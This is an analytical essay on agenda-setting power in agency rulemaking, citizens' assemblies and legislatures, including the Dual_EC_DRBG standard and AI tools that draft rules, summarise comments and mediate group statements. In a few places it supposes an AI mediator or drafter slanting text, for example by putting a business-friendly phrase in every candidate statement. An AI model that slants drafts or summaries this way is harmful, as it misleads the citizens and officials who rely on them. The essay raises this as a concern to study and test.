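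Suppose officials would choose a text at 40 on their own, but care equally about satisfying an industry that they believe wants 80. They propose 60, halfway between. If the industry does want 80, officials would learn nothing new from a comment, so the industry stays silent and the text doesn't change. If the industry really wants 100, it could move the text to 70 by saying so in a comment, which may well be worth the effort.

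In the first case, nobody comments and the draft doesn't change, but the industry has already moved the text by 20 points. A researcher who looked only at the comment period would conclude that the industry had no influence. Officials who ignored everyone might also produce a record of no comments and no changes, because groups that expected to have no effect would not bother to comment. Counting changes therefore doesn't show whether an agency listened before the comment period or never listened at all.

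The same logic makes it hard to infer bias from who comments. Groups whose wishes the officials guessed correctly have no reason to write, so the loudest commenters may be those the proposal served worst. Judge-Lord points out that agencies often receive comments and change nothing, which should not happen under the model's assumption that groups know exactly how officials will respond. In his own version, groups can be wrong about this and can comment for other reasons, such as pleasing their members or keeping the right to sue.

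Many changes after public comment can be as misleading as few. Officials who want a final figure of 60 could propose 80, wait for complaints, and then present 60 as a concession. The agency would appear from the record to have listened, even though the final text was what its officials had wanted from the start.

Recent data suggest that proposals change more than the early research implied, at least in their wording. Andrew Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 proposals with their final rules, sentence by sentence. Only 32 percent of the sentences stating what someone must, must not or may do survived in recognizable form. About 13,700 of these sentences disappeared and about 2,050 were modified, while the final rules contained about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposals.

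Agencies appear far less attached to their starting texts than the logical-outgrowth rule would suggest, but this may partly reflect Leahey's method. It compares wording, so a requirement that officials kept but thoroughly rewrote counts as one deletion and one addition. It also does not link changes to comments, and some may have come from the White House, a change of leadership or the agency's own second thoughts. The share of requirements that survived ranged from about 19 percent at the Interior Department to 57 percent at the Treasury, and Leahey suggests that some agencies may revise more before they publish.

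Officials can also influence how many objections they receive. Rachel Potter's book *Bending the Rules* (2019) examines how they use procedure to protect their rules from hostile politicians and judges. Emily Bremer's *Making the Invisible Visible* sorts these methods into writing, consultation and timing. Potter found that when the courts looked unfavorable, agencies wrote longer preambles and less readable abstracts. An unclear abstract might put off a busy interest group that would otherwise have alerted Congress or gone to court, though Potter does not think it would put off a judge.

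In *Bending the Rules Symposium Response*, Potter compares officials' timing to that of an employee who hands in a project late on a Friday, when the boss has little time to examine it. Her earlier work found that agencies tend to slow rulemaking when the political climate is hostile and speed it up when the climate improves.

The law professor Bernard Bell thinks the evidence on how officials write fits sincere officials equally well, since a long preamble may be an honest attempt to satisfy demanding judges. Potter replies that sincere officials would write the same way whatever the political climate. Her reply seems too strong for preambles, because an honest drafter would also explain more to a skeptical court. An innocent reason for making a summary less readable is harder to find. Potter sees nothing sinister in these tactics, which officials may use for a rule they believe in. Captured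 drafters could use them too, and because each step is legal, nobody would have a clear violation to report.

### An encryption standard that outlasted its critics

Sometimes commenters find a serious flaw and the text stays in anyway. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it, with three alternatives, in a 2006 standard. The method came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, which employed far more cryptographers than NIST did.

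In 2004, before the draft was public, a NIST cryptographer asked where some of the method's fixed values had come from, according to emails NIST released years later. A consultant replied that the NSA had rejected another way of choosing them, and that he was not allowed to discuss it in public. NIST released a draft for comment in late 2005. Outside researchers soon reported that the method's output was less random than it should be, but NIST adopted it anyway.

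A more alarming criticism came after adoption, in August 2007, when two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the fixed values could also have kept a secret that would let them predict the output. They did not accuse the NSA of doing this. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier brought the problem to a wide audience and advised people not to use the method. NIST left it in the standard for six more years, during which the security company RSA shipped it as the default in one of its products.

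In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had become the sole editor of this standard. Within days, NIST advised against using the method and reopened the standard for comment. It dropped the method from a new draft in 2014 and published the final revision in 2015.

NIST also asked outside experts to review how it writes cryptographic standards. The experts found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA, and NIST's advisory committee published their reports in July 2014. The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The committee also called for a more open process, and NIST issued a new statement of its procedures in 2016.

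The NSA has never confirmed that it kept such a secret. In 2015 its former research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting the method as soon as researchers found the danger. Even without proof of intent, the case shows that correct public criticism may not be enough when the drafters rely on the party under suspicion to judge it. Unlike in ordinary rulemaking, nobody could readily ask a court to make NIST answer the objections. Publishing the draft still let outsiders find the weakness and warn users who were free to choose another method.

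### AI systems that write rules and read comments

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation plans to have Google's Gemini draft its rules. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said the department didn't even need a very good rule: "We want good enough." The department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

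Several employees objected that mistakes in transportation rules can injure or kill people. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to find mistakes.

Faster drafting would increase reliance on public comment as a check while making it harder to do well. If the department doubled its proposals and a safety group still had two engineers to read them, they could spend only half as much time on each. Large companies could more easily hire extra help. Commenters can use AI systems too, which might help small groups most, since the effort needed to understand a technical proposal is one of the main things that keep them from commenting.

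AI drafting might also weaken the lobbyists who now give agencies ready-made text. Officials who can get a draft in 20 minutes need a company's 300-page version less, although they would still need facts about costs and equipment that only companies have. But the starting text would then depend partly on the AI system and on whoever built it or wrote its instructions. Google's parent company owns Waymo, whose driverless cars the department regulates. Nobody has shown that this affects what Gemini writes, but a person with the same connection would probably have to declare it.

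Agencies are also developing AI tools to sort and summarize comments, because the volume has grown so much. Marcum and Paine (2026) calculate in *How Many Comments is a Lot* that the federal website regulations.gov published about 46,000 comments on rules a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A good tool could find an important point in a letter that tired staff would have skimmed.

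In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher (2026) argues that agencies should not use AI where checking the result takes as much work as doing the task. Sorting public comments may be such a task, because the surest way to find what a summary left out is to read every comment.

Suppose 40 out of 100,000 comments raise a significant objection, and the tool finds 38 of them. If staff check its work by reading 500 comments at random, they have about a 1 percent chance of seeing either of the two it missed. Ascher suggests better tests, such as running the tool on old comments that staff have already analyzed, or checking whether it picks up new comments that staff independently consider important. If a missed objection came from a trade association, its lawyers would probably notice that the agency had not replied, but a retired engineer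 with the same objection might have no practical way to make the agency answer.

If an agency used the same system to write its proposals and summarize the comments, the system might overlook a danger while drafting and then treat a comment about it as unimportant. A shared adviser can mislead both drafters and voters in a similar way. Using a different system for the comments would help only if the two did not tend to make the same mistakes.

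The number of comments has also been unreliable. Until September 4, 2026, the form on regulations.gov let anyone attaching a file say how many people they represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that when researchers tested this on one proposal, the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. An order about a single model of Airbus aircraft is listed with 656,575 comments received and four posted. Some gaps between comments received and posted are legitimate, because agencies may post one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. The agency that runs the site removed the question but did not correct the old totals.

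False totals should have little direct effect on a rule, because the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. They can matter indirectly if journalists and politicians take a large number as a sign of public anger. They can also discredit real campaigns, which mostly come from groups that had the least access before the rule was proposed. Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure* that 100 organizations had mobilized more than 80 percent of public comments, and that most of them lobbied in the same public-interest coalitions. In the summer of 2026, reporters wrote that 500,000 people had commented on a White House proposal about federal grants, but the comment site had posted 164,654 comments. That is still an exceptional number, but an official who wanted to dismiss the comments could point to the false total.

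## Does broad public deliberation escape the drafters' control?

People who comment on a draft volunteer to do so, and many have a stake in it. A citizens' assembly recruits people by lot, has them study one subject for several weekends, and asks for recommendations. Such an assembly, like the panels in Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, is hard to capture in advance, but outsiders can still approach the people who set it up and run it.

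### Who controls each step

A government or parliament usually writes the remit, the question the assembly must answer. Organizers send random invitations and choose among the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear experts and interest groups, talk in small groups led by facilitators, draft proposals and vote on them. The authority that asked for the recommendations then decides what to do with them.

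| Step | Who usually controls it | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Government or parliament | Which questions are open |
| Selection | Organizers | Which traits the group must match |
| Evidence | Organizers or a steering committee | Who speaks, and what the briefing covers |
| Discussion | Facilitators | How members split up, and which ideas go forward |
| Drafting | Members, with lawyers and staff | The wording |
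| Final vote | Members, under the organizers' rules | What passes, singly or in blocks |
| Follow-up | Government, parliament, sometimes voters | What takes effect |

Members have most say over the drafting and the final vote. By then, other people have chosen the question and most of the evidence.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

The best reason to expect deliberation to weaken drafters is that it can prevent majority cycles, which let an agenda setter lead voters from one text to almost any other. Cycles cannot occur if everyone's preferences fit on the same line. Suppose a town must choose between coal, natural gas and wind power, and deliberation leads all its residents to see the choice as one between low cost and clean air. Those who like coal or wind best will rank gas second, so nobody will rank it last. The median resident's favorite then beats each of the others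 in a head-to-head vote, so the votes cannot cycle.

The residents only have to agree on what the choice is about, not on an answer. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion produces this kind of agreement. They used nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, spend a weekend in small groups and in question sessions with competing experts, and answer the survey again. Across the polls, participants ranked the options on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. For each issue, the researchers found the arrangement of options along a line that fitted the most people's rankings, and recorded the share of people it fitted.

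That share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The largest rise, from 52 to 80 percent, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. The average rise was 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 points among those who knew less, which suggests that learning contributed to it. But agreement on the best option fell on nine of the 13 issues.

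The measure did not rise on average for the three issues that had already received a lot of public attention, but it rose by an average of 13 points for the other ten. Most clauses of a value document would be obscure to most people, so deliberation might help more there than on a famous controversy. The statistics are rough because the measure has no known sampling distribution, but an experiment within the New Haven poll makes it more likely that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed tax sharing first and half second, and in each half most or all of the shift came around the time they discussed it.

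Drafters would keep a good deal of power even if people's rankings fitted a single line perfectly, because they have that power in the agenda-setter model, which already assumes a single line. A shared line also doesn't protect people from a question that groups the options cleverly. In the flying-club example, the members' rankings fitted a line from small planes through a mixture to large ones, and the first question still decided the result.

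Someone may also choose the scale on which members judge proposals. A briefing could present the AI system's conduct as a choice between useful and useless product advice, or between honest and manipulative selling. Members might adopt either scale, and a clause that looks moderate on the first could look extreme on the second.

One of the polls is relevant to the dispute over Australia's republic. Before the weekend of deliberation, 170 of the 330 participants who gave a first choice wanted a directly elected president, 91 wanted to keep the Queen, and only 69 preferred the model on the ballot, a president appointed by Parliament. Afterwards, 209 of 327 preferred the ballot model and 67 preferred direct election. Before deliberating, the group would have chosen direct election over the monarchy in a head-to-head vote, which supports the republicans who blamed the choice of model for their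 defeat. The poll also shows how far the views of a few hundred people who had studied the question could move from those of an electorate that mostly hadn't studied it.

### Discussion among people who heard the same thing

Discussion might also protect people from a slanted presentation. In a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One program will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody but will otherwise save nobody. When the programs were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent of people chose the certain one. When they were described in terms of deaths, so that the same program meant 400 people would die, only 22 percent did.

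James Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) gave people problems of this kind under several conditions. Some saw one wording and answered alone. Others also saw the opposite wording, or discussed the problem in a small group before answering. Some groups had all read the same version, and others were split evenly between the two. Seeing both wordings, or talking with people who had read the other one, reduced the effect of wording and often eliminated it. The effect remained stronger in groups that had all read the same version.

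A year earlier, Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had found much the same with a real political issue. Participants read an article about limits on campaign spending that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Conversation canceled the article's influence when the group had read different versions, but not when everyone had read the same one.

Members of a citizens' assembly normally get the same briefing and hear the same speakers. Their different life experiences may be enough to expose a slant, but the experiments suggest that organizers should not count on this and should invite people who would describe the problem differently. The conversations in these studies were short, whereas an assembly may last for months. The disease problems also offered two fixed options, so they didn't test whether discussion helps people notice that a third is missing.

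### What happened to the French climate proposals

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is a demanding test because its members tried to write law. President Emmanuel Macron convened it after the Yellow Vest protests, which began partly over a planned carbon tax increase. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people met over seven weekends to find fair ways of cutting greenhouse-gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the ministries.

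A governance committee of 15 ran the convention. It divided the work into five themes about energy use, such as housing and transport, which left nuclear power largely undiscussed. It also chose most of the speakers and did not act on several of the members' requests for particular people. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, who watched the sessions, found in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022) that the steering bodies significantly affected how members saw the problem but left them free to make their own choices.

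The clearest evidence that the convention acted freely is its handling of the carbon tax. Experts recommended the tax, and some observers suspected Macron of having called the convention to get it endorsed. In the second session, a few members angrily interrupted a presentation on the tax, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures, and the convention never took it up again. But 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey at the first session had supported raising the tax, so a few vocal citizens, rather than the organizers, had acted as gatekeepers and kept an option from a vote. Opinion may also have moved, since by the last session 57 percent of those voting favored a five-year moratorium on discussing an increase.

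The members' control over wording was less secure. Near the end, the housing group received a 34-page text that experts had written from its recommendations. Members complained that it was full of fines and prohibitions they had not discussed, and the experts corrected it. Lawyers then turned the proposals into legal language. The seven committee members from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the state body hosting the convention, opposed letting citizens vote on the lawyers' versions. A compromise let citizens reject a version if at least 15 of them voted against it. Sixty-eight took part and rejected five of 95 texts.

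The council had its own interests at stake, since Macron had talked of replacing it with a new chamber. The convention's remit was emissions, but its final report also made quite specific recommendations for the council's future. Members may have sincerely liked these ideas, but the council hosted the convention, needed it to succeed, and held nearly half the seats on the committee running it, so it was in a good position to suggest them.

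In the final vote, members had to approve or reject 44 blocks of measures, some with as many as 13 proposals. They learned the voting rules only a few hours beforehand, and many asked to vote on each measure separately. They passed 43 blocks, nearly all with at least 85 percent support. Giraudet and colleagues think the bundling contributed to these high levels of support.

Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals, but his promise had no legal force. As Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, points out, the prime minister's letter had committed the government only to responding publicly, and only parliament can pass laws. Ministers rewrote many of the proposals as a single bill. The government estimated that the bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the emissions target.

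How many of the convention's proposals survived depends on how one counts those that were changed. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, found that the government had adopted 18 proposals unchanged, left out 26 and adopted the rest in part. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, reached a more favorable verdict, finding that 20 percent had been implemented and another 51 percent implemented in modified form. They also found that the convention had put new ideas on the political agenda. Yet ministers had the most control over the modifications. For instance, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half, which spared many more routes.

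Averchenkova and colleagues report that the government preferred incentives to regulations and responded more to detailed recommendations. An assembly that writes precise text therefore seems to leave officials less discretion, though it then depends more on its lawyers. Members who returned in February 2021 to judge the government's response gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10, with about 20 of them giving zeros throughout, perhaps as a protest. The members as a whole rated the potential of citizens' assemblies in general at 7.6.

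The members had passed up one chance to bind the government when they voted against asking for a referendum on any of the technical measures. Some thought the public would be less informed than they were, or would treat the vote as a verdict on Macron, and some dreaded having to campaign. They did request referendums on constitutional changes, but Macron vetoed one and could not get the parliamentary support he needed to hold another. Surveys found more than 65 percent support for every measure proposed for a referendum, so the members may have been too pessimistic about the voters.

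None of this shows that an outside party captured the 150. But assemblies have mostly been advisory, and a company has little reason to spend money winning over people whose conclusions a minister can ignore. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who also observed the convention, sees it differently. In an interview with demnext, in *Politics Without Politicians*, she says that purely advisory assemblies are too weak and prone to capture, and can create an illusion of public power. Both could be right. An outsider would do better to target the officials who handle an advisory assembly's conclusions, but if the assembly were binding, the outsider would have reason to approach the organizers, the experts and eventually the members.

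Some protections are easy to put in place. Landemore told Democracy Technologies that outsiders should be able to check which experts an assembly invited and what they said. Members could also choose some of the experts, vote on measures one at a time and approve the final legal text. Letting members control the whole agenda would go further, but somebody would still have to prepare the first meeting.

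### When the proposal goes to voters

Ireland has sent assembly proposals to referendum several times, and the results differed sharply in 2018 and 2024. The first assembly considered the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. In 2017, 87 percent of its members voted against keeping the ban unchanged, and 64 percent favored allowing abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. A parliamentary committee then recommended a limit of 12 weeks. The government proposed replacing the ban with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion, and published an outline of the law it would introduce. In May 2018, 66.4 percent of voters approved the change.

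A later assembly, on gender equality, recommended in 2021 that Ireland replace a clause about women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. In March 2024 the government instead put to voters a text that committed the state only to "strive to support" care that family members give each other. Disability campaigners objected that this left care to families and promised them little, and 73.9 percent of voters rejected it.

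On the same day, 67.7 percent of voters also rejected a second question that was closer to what the assembly had asked for. Voters may therefore not have been punishing the government for rewriting the assembly's proposal. The second question would have extended the constitution's protection of the family to "durable relationships" outside marriage, a term that many voters found unclear. The campaign was also short and the government unpopular. Nobody put the assembly's own wording to a vote, so we cannot know whether it would have passed.

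The difference partly reflects what a no vote would leave in place. In 2018 it would have kept a ban with serious consequences for women, while in 2024 it kept old-fashioned language with little practical effect. Voters could therefore reject the weaker care clause without losing much, but they could not restore the stronger duty that the assembly had recommended. They got neither, which would suit a ministry that had not wanted the duty.

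In British Columbia, the approval rule decided the result. In 2004 the Canadian province asked 160 randomly selected citizens to consider how it elected its legislature. The government promised in advance to hold a referendum on any new system they proposed, so ministers could not dilute the plan. The members voted 146 to 7 for a form of proportional representation that lets voters rank candidates. In May 2005, 57.7 percent of voters approved it, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, but the old system stayed because the government had set a threshold of 60 percent. New Zealand's electoral reform, which passed with about 54 percent, would have failed under the same rule. In British Columbia's second referendum, in 2009, support fell to 39 percent.

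A high threshold does restrain captured drafters. Suppose approval requires 60 percent, which moves the deciding voter from 50 to 40 on the scale. With a fallback of 10, the furthest draft that can pass falls from 90 to 70. But with a fallback of 35, the limit is 45, so even a draft at 50, the median voter's ideal, will fail. The rule protects whatever is already in force, and the politicians who chose it in British Columbia had won their seats under the system it protected.

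### A machine that drafts for the group

An assembly is expensive (the French one cost €6.7 million), and only a few hundred people can take part. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a cheaper form of group drafting. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can make decisions legitimate.

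Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. One language model turns the opinions into many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system uses those predictions to hold a simulated election. The participants see the leading statements, rank them and write criticisms of the winner. The system then drafts revised versions and repeats the selection.

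The study involved 5,734 people. About 56 percent preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and participants rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were fellow participants who were offered a bonus for doing well, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional facilitators. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting views as well as the majority's. Tessler and colleagues also found that groups were less divided after the process, while people who only read each other's opinions were not.

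Participants' criticisms check the drafter to some extent. If a statement misrepresents somebody, that person can object, and the system is built to respond. But the system that wrote the statement also determines the response. Suppose every candidate statement about product recommendations contains the phrase "where commercially reasonable". Ranking the candidates cannot remove the phrase, because they all share it. Someone has to notice it and object. Participants have less help noticing it than members of an assembly would, because, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) observes, they cannot talk to each other directly.

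The 2024 experiments did not test a deliberately slanted machine, so they don't show how much of a slant would survive. A direct test would be to train one version to favor businesses, give it and a neutral version the same opinions and rounds of criticism, and compare their final statements. If the criticism closed the gap between the two versions, it would be a safeguard against slant.

Later critics have focused on the machine's purpose. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that designing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the method of combining opinions all reflect decisions about what deliberation is for. The participants make none of these agenda-setting decisions. A system designed to win wide endorsement may also produce vague wording, as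 human committees do, and leave the hard cases to whoever applies the text.

In a 2026 essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues describe the AI mediator's role as finding and expressing common ground, and leave other parts of deliberation to human moderators or separate systems. Whoever chooses the question and supplies the evidence would therefore keep the same power as in an ordinary assembly. Some newer methods avoid reducing everyone's views to one statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on selecting a set of statements that represents different opinions proportionally, which would make it harder for a drafter to hide a popular alternative.

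*Habermolt* addresses a different problem, the effort people must still put into reading, writing and coming back as the discussion goes on. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This could bring in many people who would never give up a weekend to take part, but it would also leave AI systems to criticize the draft. If the representatives ran on the same model as the mediator, they might well miss a phrase that the mediator had put in every candidate draft.

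## Do legislatures correct the drafts they are asked to approve?

Legislators seem better placed than anyone else to undo the work of captured drafters, because lawmaking is their job, many have staff, and they can amend a bill before voting on it. But a legislature will correct a skewed draft only if its rules allow amendments, somebody notices the problem, and the correction stays in the final text.

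### Open and closed rules

Under an open rule, any member can propose changes to a bill when the whole chamber debates it. A closed rule forbids amendments, so members have the same yes-or-no choice as voters in a referendum. The US House of Representatives also uses structured rules. Under a structured rule, members submit amendments in advance to the Rules Committee, which the majority party controls, and the committee picks which ones get a vote.

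Minority-party members lose the most from these restrictions. According to research reviewed in *The Cost of Majority-Party Bias* (2016), centrists in the majority party can lose too. They might have joined the minority to pass a moderate amendment, but they cannot if it never reaches the floor.

Legislatures often give up the right to amend. *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose* (Dahm and Glazer, 2012) cites a 2010 estimate that the House used closed rules for half of its controversial business. Under "fast track" laws, Congress can accept or reject an agreement the president has negotiated but cannot change it. Many parliamentary governments can get the same effect by making a bill a question of confidence, as Italy's prime minister did with his 1995 budget.

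The US Senate has few formal limits on amendments, but only a certain number can be pending at once. The majority leader, who has the right to speak first, can fill every available place with his own amendments. Legislative Procedure's *How Filling the Amendment Tree Closed the Senate Floor* argues that this tactic has shut other senators out. Rules that formally allow amendments may therefore give members little chance to correct a draft.

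### Why the first draft keeps an advantage

Suppose a legislature, rather than the public, has to approve the panel of seven's value document. The median legislator is at 50, the fallback is at 10, and the captured four want 100. Under a closed rule, which bars amendments, the four can get 90. Under an open rule, if amendments took no effort, somebody would move to replace 90 with 50 and a majority would agree.

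But to amend a clause, a member has to read it, understand what it would do, write something better and find the votes. Suppose she thinks this effort is worthwhile only if it moves the text by more than 10 points, and she expects any clause she reopens to end up at 50. She will then leave a draft at 60 alone. Drafters who know this can get 60, so the right to amend removes most of their advantage but not all of it. If the fallback were 40, they could get no more than 60 even under a closed rule, and the right to amend would gain the legislature nothing.

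Long drafts are harder to correct. A hundred clauses give the drafters a hundred chances to write in their own preferences, and a legislator with two aides can't study every clause. Legislators can approve the whole document with one majority vote, but they need a separate majority for each correction. Members who want the bill to pass may also vote against an amendment they like, for fear that it will delay the bill or drive away supporters.

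Good drafting can also protect a biased text. *Spatial Models of Legislative Effectiveness* (2019) drops the usual assumption that all proposals work equally well, and lets proposers put effort into better ones. If the companies' lawyers have written a clear, workable clause at 65, and the best replacement a busy legislator could write would be at 50 but full of loopholes, she might reasonably prefer the lawyers' version.

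The threat of amendment can also lead drafters to moderate a proposal before anyone else sees it. Dahm and Glazer cite work by Glazer and McMillan in which legislators, because drafting takes effort, propose policies that others will not want to amend. As with public comment on agency rules, a draft that passes unchanged may have received no scrutiny, or its drafters may have written it expecting scrutiny.

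### Committees that get the last word

In the US Congress, a small committee usually writes or revises a bill before the full chamber considers it. In 1885, Woodrow Wilson called these committees "dim dungeons of silence" because so many bills died there. But a majority of the chamber can amend a committee's bill, and 218 House members can take a bill away from a committee by signing a discharge petition. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) asked why majorities so rarely use these powers.

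The usual explanation for committees' power was that members defer to each other's committees and expect the same in return. Shepsle and Weingast thought members had too many good reasons to break such a bargain. They argued that committees are powerful because they handle a bill again after the chamber has finished with it.

In a simplified version of their example, one of three equal groups of legislators controls the committee. The committee's bill protects users' private data but also shields AI companies from lawsuits. An amendment would remove the shield.

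| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Bill as drafted | No law | Amended bill |
| Centrists | Amended bill | Bill as drafted | No law |
| Opponents | Amended bill | No law | Bill as drafted |

If the committee's role ended when it sent out the bill, the centrists and opponents would pass the amendment and then the amended bill. The committee would get its last choice, and if it had foreseen this, it would not have sent out the bill.

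Now suppose the committee can kill the bill after the floor vote. The centrists know that the committee would veto the amended bill because it prefers no law. Passing the amendment would therefore result in no law, which is the centrists' last choice. They vote against the amendment, although they agree with it, and the bill passes with the shield. To an observer, the centrists would seem to be deferring to the committee's expertise.

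Opponents might propose the amendment anyway. If the centrists can't explain to their voters why they opposed a popular change, they may have to support it. The committee then kills the bill, and the opponents get no law, which they prefer to the original draft.

The veto deters only changes that would leave the committee worse off than having no law. If the committee badly needed the privacy rules, the centrists could remove the shield without facing a veto. In a referendum, drafters gain when voters dislike what happens if the proposal fails, whereas a committee with a final veto gains when it can accept that outcome itself.

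Congressional committees got a second chance to shape their bills in conferences, where members of the House and Senate settled differences between their versions. Both chambers then voted on the result without amendments. Shepsle and Weingast counted conferences from 1981 to 1983, excluding two exceptionally large budget bills, and found that members of the committees responsible for the bill filled more than 99 percent of the places. Perhaps a quarter of laws in that period needed a conference, including nearly all the major ones.

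Congress now holds far fewer conferences, and party leaders often negotiate the final text themselves. The argument applies to whoever negotiates that text, although a party leader may have different aims from the committee that wrote the bill.

In the model, a settled policy can survive a large change in the membership of a whole chamber, but a change in one chamber's committee can upset it. Shepsle and Weingast point to the Federal Trade Commission, whose policy shifted sharply in the 1970s after the membership of the Senate committee overseeing it changed. An outsider would therefore do better to win over a few committee members than many ordinary legislators. A committee that can keep returning with new bills may gain still more, as Ali and colleagues proved for repeated proposals.

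### Private bodies that write public law

Private organizations draft some of the legislation that American legislators vote on. The Uniform Law Commission, formally the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, writes statutes and recommends them to the states. Governors appoint its members, who are lawyers, judges and academics. The American Law Institute, which chooses its own members, writes summaries of the law that guide judges. Together they wrote the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs much of American business.

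Schwartz and Scott (1995), in *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures*, modeled these bodies as legislatures with members, procedures and lobbyists, whereas lawyers had generally thought of them as disinterested experts. Schwartz and Scott predicted a strong bias toward existing law and expected most new rules to be abstract, leaving a lot to judges. They predicted that clear, specific rules would usually appear when one interest group dominated the process and would usually serve that group. Such rules suit the group because they give judges less room to take back what it has won.

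Members of the American Law Institute have little time to correct a draft. A few academics called reporters write it, a council reviews it, and the full membership then discusses it at an annual meeting where no subject gets more than a day and a half. State legislatures are the next check on uniform laws. According to Schwartz and Scott, legislatures often reject these laws, but when they accept one they commonly enact it as written. One reason is that a uniform law is useful only if the states adopt the same text, and even a sensible amendment makes it less uniform.

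Schwartz and Scott considered their conclusions tentative because their evidence was largely anecdotal and came from business law. They also excluded technical subjects in which nobody has much at stake. *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"* discusses a later test, the long deadlock over revising the code's article on sales, which Scott thought the model had predicted. The two bodies finally approved amendments in 2003 but withdrew them in 2011 because no state had enacted them. State legislatures could evidently refuse a text from experts, but refusing left them with the old article rather than a better one.

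### Who uses ready-made bills?

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies and state legislators together to write conservative, pro-business "model bills" that legislators can introduce in their home states. Companies paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators paid $50, when Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied the group in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* Corporate members could block drafts that most of the legislators on a task force wanted. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that when he was a legislator he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

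Hertel-Fernandez obtained an internal ALEC list of 231 state laws based on its bills in 1995 and combined it with a survey of state legislators from the same year. States passed more ALEC bills when their legislators were conservative, had less money for staff and research, and spent less of their time on policy. His model predicted about 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy and about two in the state where they spent the largest. The median state passed three.

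He found a similar pattern among 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. ALEC bills made up a predicted 17 percent of the legislation sponsored by members with no committee leadership role, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more such roles, who usually had more staff and expertise. Among the most conservative members, the predicted shares were 35 percent and 10 percent. Having less staff and expertise made almost no difference among the most liberal members, so legislators seem to borrow mainly from people they already agree with.

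California's legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills that year and New York's introduced 37, but neither state was among those that passed the most. Their well-staffed legislatures may have stopped bills that others would have let through, though both states were also fairly liberal. Hertel-Fernandez could not prove that more staff would have changed the results, because he had detailed records for only one year and no comparable group on the left to study.

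### Ten thousand copied bills

In 2019 USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a much larger investigation. Reporters at the two newspapers used a computer program to compare nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress with known model bills. They found at least 10,000 bills introduced over eight years that were almost entirely copied from model bills. More than 2,100 of these became law, and over 4,000 benefited industry. The program looked for matching text, so it missed bills that reworded a model bill's ideas.

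Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* estimates that legislators derived 10,370 bills from nearly 1,000 ALEC proposals between 1995 and 2013, and that 1,573 of those bills became law. The count includes bills that shared either concepts or language with the proposals.

Roughly four out of five copied bills failed in the newspapers' count, and about 85 percent failed in the other. These rates are weak evidence that legislatures are good at catching copied bills, since most bills of every kind fail, often because nobody schedules a vote. Copying also doesn't mean that a bill is bad or that anyone captured its sponsor. Some of the copied bills increased penalties for human trafficking or made it easier for soldiers to vote, and liberal groups write model bills too. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism*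 warns against making sweeping claims about special interests without comparing model bills with the other sources legislators take text from.

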